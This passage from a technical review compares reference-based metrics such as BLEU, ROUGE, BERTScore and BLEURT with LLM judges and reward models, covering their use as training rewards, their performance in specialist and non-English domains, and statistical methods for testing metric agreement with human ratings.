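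The brevity penalty offers another explanation. Suppose two responses have 100 and 120 words:

| Length of reference | Penalty factor, 100 words | Penalty factor, 120 words | Advantage of the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 words | 0.55 | 0.72 | 31% |
| 450 words | 0.030 | 0.064 | 112% |

With the long reference, a response with 20% more words scores more than twice as high, and a shorter response can rarely make up the difference through its choice of words. BLEU then behaves much like the length rule. Using several references reduces this effect, because the penalty uses the reference closest in length to the response. Some penalty still helps, since neither n-gram precision alone nor the penalty alone reached a high agreement rate.

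#### Writing, code and mathematics

The team also ran BLEU on 18,219 Chatbot Arena votes in six domains, with Claude's answers as references. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did badly on mathematics and reasoning. They suspect this is because the same expression can be written in many ways and because the tokeniser handles equations poorly. For example, if the reference answer is "1/2", the tokeniser splits it into three tokens. The wrong answer "1/3" shares two of them, while the correct answer "0.5" shares none.

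The good result on writing is harder to explain, because writing requests allow the most variety. Format may partly explain it. One request asked for a verdict on some financial advice as a JSON object, which has named fields. The response in that format got a BLEU of 8.7, and one in plain prose got 2.7. Users penalise a response that ignores the requested format, and its BLEU score is also lower if the reference follows that format.

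### Why the rates differ by fourteen points

Much of the gap between 60.3% and 74.2% comes from the test data, because every method did worse on HREF. Lining up similar methods shows this:

| Method | HREF | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the two length rules | 53.2% (shorter) | 65.1% (longer) |
| Word overlap with one reference | 60.3% (ROUGE) | over 72% (BLEU) |
| A strong method without a reference | 66.2% (Llama judge) | 76.7% (8B reward model) |

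In both studies, word overlap beat the length rule by about seven points and trailed the stronger method by four to six.

Length balancing explains much of the difference in the first row. Chatbot Arena users tended to prefer longer responses, and Claude's references were longer than the responses, so BLEU's brevity penalty also favoured longer responses. HREF's sampling removed most of that advantage. The Arena result is still valid, since users did choose those responses, but BLEU would agree with people somewhat less on data where they don't favour length.

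The two test sets also handle close comparisons differently. Chang and colleagues dropped every tie, so only pairs where the voter saw a difference remain. HREF kept pairs on which four annotators split evenly, and no method can score more than 50% on those.

The source of the references probably helped BLEU too. When Lyu and colleagues replaced HREF's human-written references with answers by GPT-4 Turbo, agreement went up for ROUGE and RoBERTa but down for the LLM judges. They attribute this to style, because models' answers resemble one another more than they resemble human writing. A metric can therefore find matches more easily with a model-written reference, but some of those matches reflect shared style rather than shared content. Skopek and colleagues' results on instructed summaries suggest that references can also favour responses from the same model family. The Arena study doesn't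 check for this bias.

How close the reference is to the responses matters as well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RevisEval*, used GPT-4's own answers as references on MT-Bench and had BERTScore pick the better of two responses. Its picks matched people's more often when the reference was more similar to the responses. They therefore had a language model improve one of the two responses, chosen at random, and used the result as the reference. With a small Llama model doing the revising, the agreement rates were:

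| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 64.5% | 63.9% | 51.6% |
| ROUGE | 62.0% | 63.5% | 51.6% |
| BERTScore | 62.3% | 62.3% | 54.4% |
| The same Llama model, trained as a judge | 67.4% | 61.1% | 51.1% |

The metrics were about as good as a judge built from the same small model. GPT-4, judging without a reference, got 81.2%, 70.9% and 72.6%. LLMBar is hard because many of its bad responses look better on the surface than the good ones, and all three metrics were close to guessing on it. A revised reference also biases word-overlap scores, because it shares text with whichever response the reviser started from. Choosing that response at random stops the bias from favouring one side on average, but the shared text still causes errors in individual choices.

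### BLEU as a training reward

Chang and colleagues then trained models with BLEU as the only reward. Their method, also called BLEUBERI, uses the GRPO algorithm. The model writes eight answers to an instruction, BLEU scores each against the reference, and the training step makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. From a pool of 50,000 instructions, they used the 5,000 on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU.

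BLEUBERI compares this with the same algorithm using either the 8B reward model or random rewards, and with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the references directly. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks, each on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
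| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU as the reward clearly improved all three models and brought them within 2.4 points of those trained with the reward model. The control runs with random rewards show that the improvement came from BLEU's scores and not from the training procedure alone. On a benchmark's creative tasks, the larger Qwen model scored 66.7 with the BLEU reward and 67.2 with the reward model, so matching a single reference did not noticeably harm its creative writing. The BLEU-trained model had a higher automatic fact-checking score on two of three question sets and about the same score on the third.

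Because a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded all four benchmarks, two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of outputs without knowing which model wrote which. The first judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward-model-trained model's in 67.5% of pairs, and the second in 52.5%. The second annotator preferred the reward-model version in the other 47.5%, so if they rated more than 5% of pairs as ties, they preferred it more often than the BLEU version. The two annotators also agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.34 on the 63 pairs where both had a preference. The check is good evidence that training on BLEU did not make quality collapse, but it is too small to show that the two models are equally good.

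#### Does successful training make BLEU a good measure?

BLEU's usefulness in training supports its use in evaluation only to a limited extent. In training, BLEU compares eight answers by the same model to the same instruction, which removes most differences in style and ability. It can be wrong about many of these groups of answers as long as its errors aren't all in the same direction. An evaluator who compares two unrelated models has neither advantage.

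Much of the improvement from training with BLEU may also come from the references. Training the models to imitate the references for the same number of steps, without a metric, worked better than the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and equally well on Llama. A good score after training is therefore as much evidence for the quality of the references as for BLEU. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) tested selection without references, picking the best of several answers by their word overlap with the instruction. A response that simply repeated the instruction would get a perfect score by this measure. On two of four benchmarks, the results got worse as the number of answers to choose from grew.

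It is unclear whether references that make BLEU agree more often with human judgements also work better for training. Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model with references from five different models and correlated the resulting scores with BLEU's agreement rate for each source. They call the correlation of 0.34 moderately strong, but with only five points its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.94. BLEU's agreement rate with Gemini's references was 69.5%, but the model trained with them scored 34.6, hardly above its starting score. Training with references from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model than Gemini, raised the score to 41.9.

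#### A later comparison with reference-guided judges

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested metrics as training signals in a second round of training. They first trained two models to imitate answers by DeepSeek-V3. Each model then wrote five answers to each of 60,000 instructions, a scoring method picked the best and the worst, and the second round trained the model to prefer the best. The table gives results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

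| Scoring method in the second round | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 53.9, 42.2 | 48.8, 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4, 52.1 | 50.9, 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8, 53.0 | 55.3, 64.5 |
| The model as its own judge, no reference | 67.5, 53.8 | 65.1, 71.8 |
| The model as its own judge, with reference | 73.1, 58.7 | 70.0, 74.1 |
| Reward model | 73.9, 58.6 | 66.8, 72.2 |

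Training with ROUGE or BERTScore improved every result beyond what imitation had achieved, so these metrics can distinguish a model's better answers from its worse ones to some degree. But training with a judge that had the same references improved results far more, especially on AlpacaEval, where the judge added about 20 points and ROUGE only two. Shi and colleagues conclude that such judges are more effective than the older metrics for this kind of training. They did not test BLEU and used a different training algorithm, so their results challenge BLEUBERI's approach but are not a failed replication of it.

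Their reference-guided judges also averaged 82.7% on HREF across eleven models, compared with 67.9% for the original study's best judge. The two figures are probably not comparable. The same eleven judges averaged 79.2% even with the original HREF prompt and references written by GPT-4o, although most of them are smaller than the Llama model that scored 67.9%. This gap suggests that the two teams used different subsets of the pairs or different scoring rules.

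## Specialist answers, long writing and other languages

BLEU was poor at predicting Chatbot Arena votes on mathematics and reasoning questions. Statistics problems are a harder test of this weakness, because a solution can contain all the right terms and still reach the wrong result.

### Statistics problems

In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) gave 50 statistics questions to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: LLaMA and Mistral, each before and after extra training on statistics, and a version of DeepSeek built for mathematics. Several people marked each answer from 0 to 5 for correctness, explanation and reasoning, which counted for 40%, 35% and 25% of the combined score. DeepSeek and the two models given extra training also marked the answers, using a reference solution and the same marking scheme.

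The table gives Kendall's tau with the average human mark over all 250 answers. The team broke ties at random, so tau converts directly into the share of answer pairs ranked in the same order as the average human marks.

| Method | Tau, correctness | Tau, combined mark | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.047 | 0.022 | 51% |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.080 | 0.082 | 54% |
| BLEU | 0.110 | 0.098 | 55% |
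| DeepSeek as judge | 0.275 | 0.298 | 65% |
| Retrained Mistral as judge | 0.461 | 0.482 | 74% |
| Retrained LLaMA as judge | 0.474 | 0.536 | 77% |

If the answers were independent, a metric unrelated to the marks would have a tau between about -0.08 and 0.08 95% of the time. BLEU is just outside that range and BERTScore is well inside it, but neither would be much use to a teacher.

These results are for single answers, and only 500 of the 31,125 pairs (1.6%) contain two answers to the same question. The study doesn't test how well the metrics rank the five models, and it leaves out ROUGE and BLEURT.

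One question asks for the chance that exactly two of four balls drawn from an urn are white. The reference ends with 0.375 and a model's correct solution ends with 3/8, so BLEU finds no match between the two results. Another question asks how likely a gambler with $50 is to reach $200 before going broke. The correct answer is 0.25. A model arrived at 0.0519 through an invalid calculation, but DeepSeek, as a judge, gave it 3.5 out of 5 for each quality. DeepSeek was the worst of the three judges, although it wrote the best answers of the five models.

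Overlap metrics did somewhat better on business decisions. *EuroExec* (2026) compares scores for 32 questions with experts' written answers. For individual answers, Pearson's r with the human marks was 0.27 for BLEU and 0.37 for a variant of ROUGE-L, but these correlations did not hold for the ranking of models. The comparison does not include BERTScore or BLEURT.

### German law exams

Word overlap predicted human grades much better in law. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) collects German exam cases in which a student must apply the law to a set of facts. Part of the study compares metrics with human grades on 45 solutions to 15 cases. Each case has one solution by a person working alone, one by a person with AI help and one by a language model. Three reviewers graded each solution out of 100 without knowing who had written it.

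| Method | All 45 solutions | 30 written by people | 15 written by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| BERTScore | – | – | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

These are Pearson correlations with the average human grade, for single solutions pooled across cases. On the 15 model-written solutions, both overlap metrics correlated more strongly with human grades than the judge did, although the judge was given the reference and a detailed marking scheme. Fifteen solutions are too few to establish that the metrics are better, and ROUGE's 95% interval on them runs from about 0.26 to 0.88. The study did not test BLEURT.

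The form of the exam makes this result plausible. A German case solution names the legal rule, defines its conditions, checks the facts against each condition and states the result. A good solution must cite particular provisions, such as "§ 823 Abs. 1 BGB" on liability for damage, and use established definitions, so two good solutions share many phrases. A model that picks the wrong provision loses marks and also shares fewer words with the reference solution. Nagl and colleagues found that this was the typical error of the weaker models. Stronger models more often wrote over 2,000 words with too little depth, a fault that overlap metrics are less likely to detect. The reviewers also graded against the reference solution, so their marks were likely to correlate somewhat with any measure of closeness to it.

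Length also explains part of the correlation between overlap and human grades, which weakened but did not disappear when the team controlled for length.

The study can compare the metrics' rankings of models only with the judge's scores. On the 15 cases, ROUGE's ranking of twelve models had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the judge's, BERTScore's 0.83 and BLEU's 0.69. Based on the published averages, BLEU's ranking was only slightly closer to the judge's than a ranking by average word count, which has a correlation of 0.63 with the judge's. BLEU's ranking correlates with the word-count ranking at 0.95, compared with 0.68 for ROUGE's. The three models with the shortest solutions, at 691 to 825 words, have the three lowest BLEU scores and the three lowest grades from the judge.

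The judge's correlation of 0.76 with the human grades is good for specialist work. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports correlations between judges and medical experts from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. But agreement with this judge is not the same as agreement with people, because a metric could match the judge partly by making the same mistakes.

The advantage of overlap metrics also depends on the format. On 531 short legal questions that require a yes or no and a brief reason, ROUGE's correlation with the judge on individual answers was 0.25, compared with 0.69 on the 15 long cases. Writing yes instead of no changes one word in an answer of about a hundred, but it can ruin the answer.

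### Long writing in Chinese

*HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics on Chinese stories, speeches and reports, which have no required provisions or definitions. In the easiest of its three tasks, a model fills in paragraphs missing from an existing text. In the other two, it expands an outline or writes from only a topic and a one-sentence summary. Professional writing served as the reference. Thirty-six annotators with a background in writing rated nine models' answers to 221 instructions on a scale of 1 to 5, and each text received two ratings.

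The first four columns below give system-level Kendall's tau, and the last gives Pearson's r. BLEU-1 is BLEU with single tokens only.

| Method | Missing paragraphs | Outline | Topic only | All tasks | All tasks, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| BLEURT | 0.06 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| GPT-4o with a detailed rubric, ten runs | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
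| Tree-of-Writing | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Tree-of-Writing, the team's own judging method, has language models score aspects such as logic and language separately, then combines the scores using weights that a model chooses for each instruction. The study does not include BERTScore.

When the task was to fill in a missing paragraph, BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L ranked the models as well as the best judge did. The surrounding text limits what can fill the gap, much as a source document limits a summary. With less context, ROUGE-L lost most of its predictive value, while BLEU-1 lost less. Across all tasks, BLEU-1 ordered 28 of the 36 pairs of models correctly, compared with 19 for ROUGE-L and 33 for Tree-of-Writing.

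Feng and colleagues take the gap between BLEU and ROUGE-L as a sign that precision matters more than recall in this kind of writing. Word order could also explain the gap. There is no reason to expect two independent stories to use their shared words in the same order, and BLEU-1, unlike ROUGE-L, ignores order.

The paper attributes BLEURT's failure to a weak underlying model, but it doesn't name the checkpoint, and truncation may be the cause. The references for the second and third tasks average about 1,300 to 1,700 characters, so even a checkpoint with the longer 512-token limit probably compared little more than the openings.

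The ranking is also uncertain because it covers only nine models. BLEU-1's overall r of 0.75 has a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.94. The team also replaced about a tenth of the human references with outputs by GPT-4o, GLM-4-Plus or Gemini 2.0 Flash that experts preferred to the originals. It evaluated all three of these models, so the replacement references may favour their answers.

A second experiment altered 50 model-written texts in ways that should lower their scores. Dropping up to three paragraphs or sentences lowered BLEU from 24.7 to 17.4, but repeating up to three paragraphs raised it to 28.9, probably because the longer texts incurred a smaller brevity penalty. The repetition lowered BLEURT by only 0.35 points from 37.4. GPT-3's high score in the SemScore study had suggested that BLEURT barely penalises repetitive text, and this result supports that suspicion, at least for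 long Chinese outputs.

### How much a judge gains from a reference

*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, tested judges on single comparisons. It used 200 writing instructions, 50 for each of four tasks, and paired responses that people had rated. GPT-5.2 scored both responses in each pair, and the table gives the percentage of pairs in which it gave the higher score to the response the human raters preferred.

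| Task | Full prompt | Without rubric | Without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in missing passages | 88 | 76 | 72 |
| Expand an outline | 88 | 78 | 64 |
| Revise a draft after feedback | 90 | 74 | 64 |
| Write a whole text from an instruction | 92 | 72 | 56 |

The reference helped most on the most open-ended task, where the judge without one was hardly better than chance. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern on Natural Instructions, where references helped it much more on short answers than on long ones. One difference is that the references there were often a single sentence, whereas here the judge could compare each response with a complete professional text. The team also wrote each instruction to fit an existing text, so the reference could give the judge information that the instruction left out.

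All the percentages are even, as they would be with 50 pairs per task. If so, the 56% has a margin of error of about 14 points, far too small to explain the drop from 92%. *RAVEL* tests none of the four metrics, so it can't show whether BLEU or BERTScore would work well with the same references.

At the system level, the benefit of a reference was less consistent. *HoWToBench* tested two judge models, DeepSeek and Gemini, with three judging methods on 300 samples. Removing the reference lowered Pearson's r in four of the six combinations and raised it in two. The largest change was a rise from 0.16 to 0.70, for Gemini with the basic prompt. Averaging over many texts may make up for some of what a judge misses without a reference, but it can't explain why including one would lower the correlation.

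The paper also concludes that human references work better than model-written ones, but its results only partly support this. With DeepSeek as the judge, references written by o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher correlations than human references under all three methods. Under Tree-of-Writing, for example, the correlations were 0.82 for o3-mini, 0.78 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.75 for human references.

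### Arabic: short answers and attached words

In Arabic, a model's style strongly affected its scores. *BALSAM* (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 22 models on tasks from 13 categories, using BLEU for translation and a variant of ROUGE-L for everything else. Three people then rated each model's answers to 254 of the questions for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 3.

On tasks other than translation, ROUGE ranked the small model SILMA-9B first and DeepSeek V3 sixteenth, while human raters ranked SILMA-9B eighteenth and DeepSeek V3 fourth. SILMA-9B's answers were short, and so were many references. Extra words lowered the scores of correct answers, as they did for wordy English answers to factual questions. If the reference is "Paris", for example, a 25-word answer that includes it has a ROUGE-L of only 0.08. A reference this short contains no three- or four-word sequences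 for BLEU to match.

Arabic attaches some short words to the next one, so "book" and "the book" are two different strings and an exact match between them fails. ROUGE-L had trouble with synonyms in Swedish, but in Arabic it can miss even the same noun.

To reduce the effect of style, Al-Matham and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract the concise answer from each response and then ran the metrics again. Gemini also rated the extracted answers as a judge. The table gives Pearson's r with the human scores, before and then after extraction:

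| Category | ROUGE | BLEU | BERTScore | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.34, then 0.81 | 0.32, then 0.49 | 0.41, then 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Information extraction | 0.14, then 0.66 | 0.51, then 0.77 | 0.03, then 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Translation | 0.51, then 0.81 | 0.48, then 0.75 | 0.39, then 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Summarisation | −0.39, then −0.75 | −0.19, then −0.68 | 0.09, then −0.60 | 0.93 |
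| Creative writing | −0.51, then −0.48 | −0.61, then −0.58 | −0.63, then −0.39 | 0.82 |
| Mean of 13 categories | 0.11, then 0.33 | 0.13, then 0.19 | 0.18, then 0.35 | 0.92 |

Extraction helped ROUGE and BERTScore in ten of the thirteen categories and BLEU in nine. It helped most where a response contains a definite answer surrounded by other text. It made all three metrics worse on summaries, which contain no such answer. The study did not test BLEURT.

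The paper does not state how it grouped the scores. The values are most likely correlations between the models' averages in each category, so they would measure how well each metric ranks models. They may also depend heavily on which models are included. For creative writing, the published average ROUGE and human scores of all 21 models with results have a correlation of about +0.62. Without the two weakest models, Mistral Large and DBRX, the correlation is −0.47, close to the −0.51 in the table. These calculations are approximate because the published ROUGE averages cover the whole test set and the human ones cover a sample. Still, they suggest that ROUGE could identify two very poor models but tended to rank the rest in the wrong order.

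The judge's mean correlation of 0.92 is with the average of three human raters, which contains less noise than one rater's scores. The 0.75 correlation is between pairs of human raters, and the two figures may also come from different groupings. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a person.

### A ROUGE default that discards Cyrillic

A software failure can look like a weakness of the metric. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) compared metrics with human ratings of answers to questions about local knowledge in Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian, and of their English translations. It used the default ROUGE program, whose tokeniser skips most Cyrillic characters. These are Spearman correlations for single answers. The metric chrF counts shared runs of characters.

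| Metric | Czech | Ukrainian | Ukrainian set in English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| BLEU, runs of up to four words | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| chrF | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Only ROUGE's correlation dropped sharply from Czech to Ukrainian. BLEU's and chrF's did not, which suggests that the Ukrainian answers were not simply harder to score. ROUGE's remaining correlation of 0.14 may come from whatever the tokeniser kept, such as numbers and names in Latin letters. ROUGE-4, which needs four surviving words in a row, had no defined correlation.

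The study tested all four metrics, and its BLEURT results show that the choice of checkpoint can matter as much. On the Czech answers, BLEURT's correlation with human judgements was 0.63 using a smaller version of BLEURT-20, 0.62 using the tiny default test model, and only 0.36 using an older checkpoint, bleurt-base-512.

The tokeniser also distorted the study's main experiment. Eigler and colleagues had language models damage reference texts by known amounts, then checked whether metrics ranked in the same order on this artificial data as on human ratings. For translation from Czech to Ukrainian, the two rankings had a correlation of up to 0.95. They attribute the high correlation partly to ROUGE, which failed on both kinds of data and so ranked near the bottom both times.

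The same default could affect other languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. It probably did not affect the Arabic results, because many models averaged about 0.2 on ROUGE for creative writing, which would hardly be possible if the tokeniser had discarded the Arabic letters. Anyone can check an installation by scoring a sentence with no digits or Latin letters against itself. The score should be 1, but it will be 0 if the tokeniser has discarded the whole sentence.

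## Better tests than one correlation over model averages

The SemScore study ranked SemScore above BERTScore because SemScore's model averages correlated more strongly with the human grades (0.970 against 0.944). The order might have been different with another twelve models. Researchers should check how easily chance could produce such a lead before treating it as real.

### The Williams test

Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2015), in *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics*, recommend comparing two metrics with the Williams test, which accounts for how strongly the metrics' scores correlate with each other.

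Let r₁ and r₂ be the two metrics' correlations with the human scores, r₁₂ the correlation between the metrics, and n the number of models. The software package nlpstats calculates the test statistic as follows:

K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2 r₁ r₂ r₁₂

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √( (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / ( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ((r₁ + r₂)/2)² (1 − r₁₂)³ ) )

It then gets a p-value from a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. The SemScore paper doesn't give r₁₂ for SemScore and BERTScore, so this table tries three values:

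| r₁₂ | t | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.32 |
| 0.98 | 1.62 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 2.58 | 0.03 |

SemScore's lead would be significant at the 5% level only if the two metrics' averages had a correlation above about 0.988. That is possible, since they rank the models almost identically, but nobody can check it without the scores.

The same lead in correlation is stronger evidence when the two metrics' scores are more alike. A metric can therefore significantly outperform more metrics just because its scores resemble theirs, so Graham and colleagues advise against choosing the metric with the most significant wins. They accept any metric that no other metric significantly outperforms.

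The test also assumes normally distributed scores, and it rarely finds a difference between metrics with moderate correlations. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) illustrate the second problem with German–English results from the 2019 WMT contest, where the metrics' correlations averaged 0.9. The test found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics. When they lowered the correlations to an average of 0.6, it found three.

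### Resampling instructions, models or both

Deutsch and colleagues prefer resampling, which doesn't assume that the scores follow a normal distribution. They use bootstrapping to calculate confidence intervals. A program samples from a table of N models and M instructions, drawing N models and M instructions at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It builds new metric and human tables from those rows and columns, calculates the correlation, and repeats this many times. The 95% confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the correlations.

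Another option is to draw new instructions and keep the models fixed. The interval then applies only to those models and is little guide to how the metric would perform on later ones. Drawing models as well usually widens the interval, because a correlation can depend heavily on a few of them. In the SemScore study, about 11% of the draws would contain neither GPT-3 nor LLaMA, the two base models behind most of BLEURT's errors.

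To compare the versions, Deutsch and colleagues split summarisation data into two halves that shared no systems or documents. They used one half to calculate an interval for the correlation of QAEval, a summarisation metric, and checked whether it contained QAEval's correlation on the other half. The table shows how often it did for system-level Pearson's r.

| Resampled | 58 systems, 48 inputs | 16 systems, 100 inputs | 25 systems, 100 inputs |
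|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Both | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Neither (Fisher's formula) | 72% | 87% | 85% |

They take 95% as the target and recommend resampling both systems and inputs. But the correlation on the second half is also an estimate. If the two halves are equally noisy, a correct 95% interval should contain it only about 83% of the time. Judged against 83%, resampling both gives intervals that are about right on the first dataset and too wide on the other two. Fisher's formula, which gave the intervals for the SemScore study earlier, does reasonably well on the two smaller sets of systems. Resampling only the inputs gives intervals that are too narrow on all three datasets, so the choice of systems causes more of the uncertainty than the choice of inputs.

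To compare two metrics, Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which randomly swaps scores between them. After both metrics are put on the same scale, the test can swap all the scores for a model, all the scores for an instruction, or the scores for single answers. Gao and colleagues used the same kind of test in their comparison of correlation measures.

The published ranks allow a small version of this test on SemScore and BERTScore. The two metrics rank only GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 differently, so there are four outcomes, depending on whether the metrics' ranks are swapped for either model, both or neither. SemScore keeps its lead of one pair if neither model's ranks are swapped, and BERTScore gets that lead if both are. If only one model's ranks are swapped, the two models tie under both metrics and neither metric leads. SemScore's lead appears in one of the four outcomes,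 so the p-value is 0.25.

With scores for every answer, the test can detect much smaller differences. Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE-1 with a weakened version that used only a random share of each summary's words. The test that swaps single answers detected the weakened version more often than the Williams test or a bootstrap test, both of which almost never detected it at the system level. On two of the three sets of summary ratings, BERTScore did significantly better in this test at the input level than all the other metrics, which did not include BLEU or BLEURT.

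### Accuracy on pairs of close models

A significant difference between two metrics doesn't show that either can separate two similar models. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, measure this more directly with system-level pairwise accuracy:

accuracy = pairs of models that the metric's averages order as the human averages do ÷ all pairs

Without ties, pairwise accuracy equals (1 + Kendall's tau)/2. Exact ties between model averages are rare, so it doesn't need the tie calibration used when comparing single answers. Its main advantage is that researchers can calculate it separately for easy and difficult pairs.

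Kocmi and colleagues analysed 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 translation systems. The raters were paid bilingual speakers who saw the source sentence but no reference translation, so they could not favour translations that resembled one. For each pair of systems, a significance test on the ratings showed how clearly people distinguished the two. The fourth row below is calculated from the other published figures.

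| Pairs | Number | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 74.6% | 78.3% | 80.0% |
| Very clear human difference (p below 0.001) | 1,176 | 94.6% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Less clear human difference (p from 0.001 to 0.05) | 541 | 74.3% | 81.0% | 84.1% |
| No significant human difference | 1,627 | 60% | 64% | 65% |

BLEU was less than four points behind BLEURT on the clearest pairs, but almost ten points behind on the less clear ones. Easy pairs hide such gaps, as outlying systems did in *Tangled up in BLEU*. The last row is hard to interpret because the human ranking of those pairs may be wrong.

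A developer without human ratings can still test whether the difference between two systems' metric scores is significant. When Kocmi and colleagues ignored pairs without a significant metric difference, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 83.4% for BLEU and from 80.0% to 92.0% for BLEURT. For BLEU, this excluded roughly 1,380 of the 3,344 pairs, and human ratings differed significantly in 27% of those excluded.

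A metric can also look more accurate than it is if developers used it to choose the models being tested. Kocmi's team had used BLEU to decide which new versions of its own systems to show to human raters. On 161 pairs of such versions, BLEU agreed with people 99.4% of the time, more often than any other metric. On 246 comparisons with outside systems, it agreed 90.7% of the time and BLEURT 93.5%. One explanation the team gives is that versions people would have liked but BLEU scored lower never reached the raters. The other is that the internal pairs were easy, since most metrics did very well on them. A company that has selected its chatbots by ROUGE or BERTScore would have the same problem testing that metric on its own models.

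### Partial credit for uncertain comparisons

Like tau, pairwise accuracy ignores the size of a difference and takes few distinct values. For fourteen English–German systems in 2022, it gave 21 metrics only eleven different scores. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, propose soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which WMT adopted that year:

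SPA = average over all pairs of models i and j of (1 − |pᵢⱼʰ − pᵢⱼᵐ|)

Here pᵢⱼʰ is a one-sided p-value for model i being better than model j according to the human ratings, and pᵢⱼᵐ is the same for the metric. Both come from a permutation test with 1,000 permutations, each of which randomly swaps the two models' scores on each input. A value near 0 favours model i, a value near 1 favours model j, and 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish them.

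Suppose the human p-value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.40. Both values rank model i higher, so ordinary pairwise accuracy is 1. SPA is 1 − |0.02 − 0.40| = 0.62, because people clearly preferred model i and the metric's scores barely separated the two models. If the metric's p-value were 0.60 instead, ordinary accuracy would drop to 0, but SPA would drop only to 0.42.

This makes SPA less sensitive to small changes in the data. On six translation datasets, SPA yielded 31% more significant differences between metrics than ordinary accuracy did. It also penalises a metric that clearly separates two models that people rate equally. For example, if the p-value is 0.5 for the human ratings and 0.01 for the metric, the pair scores 0.51.

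However, SPA uses p-values, which depend on the number of inputs as well as the size of the difference. With enough inputs, almost every p-value approaches 0 or 1, and SPA becomes ordinary pairwise accuracy. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) call SPA a heuristic because p-values are neither effect sizes nor calibrated probabilities. On their six datasets, SPA also separated fewer pairs of metrics than system-level Pearson's r did, though more than Kendall's tau.

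### How noisy ratings limit a correlation

Even a perfect metric can't correlate perfectly with ratings that contain random error. This error also limits pairwise accuracy, and *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) recommends publishing an upper bound alongside the accuracy score.

Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates the bound for Pearson's r from the individual ratings. Let V be the variance of the average ratings across answers. For each answer, divide the variance of its individual ratings by the number of ratings, and let E be the mean of the results. E estimates how much of V is noise, so:

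ceiling = √((V − E) / V)

Suppose three people rate each answer, V is 0.50, and the ratings of one answer have a variance of 0.60. Then E is 0.60/3 = 0.20 and the ceiling is √(0.30/0.50) = 0.77. With twelve raters, E would fall to 0.05 and V to 0.35, and the ceiling would rise to 0.93. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives an equivalent bound from the number of votes per item.

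The square of the ceiling estimates how well the average ratings would correlate with those from a second, similar group of raters. Cumlin checked this by splitting the raters of speech clips, films and music into two groups. On one set of speech clips, the formula predicted a correlation of 0.798 between the groups, and the actual value was 0.801. He recommends using at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. The published SemScore results use a single grade for each answer, so the formula can't be applied to them.

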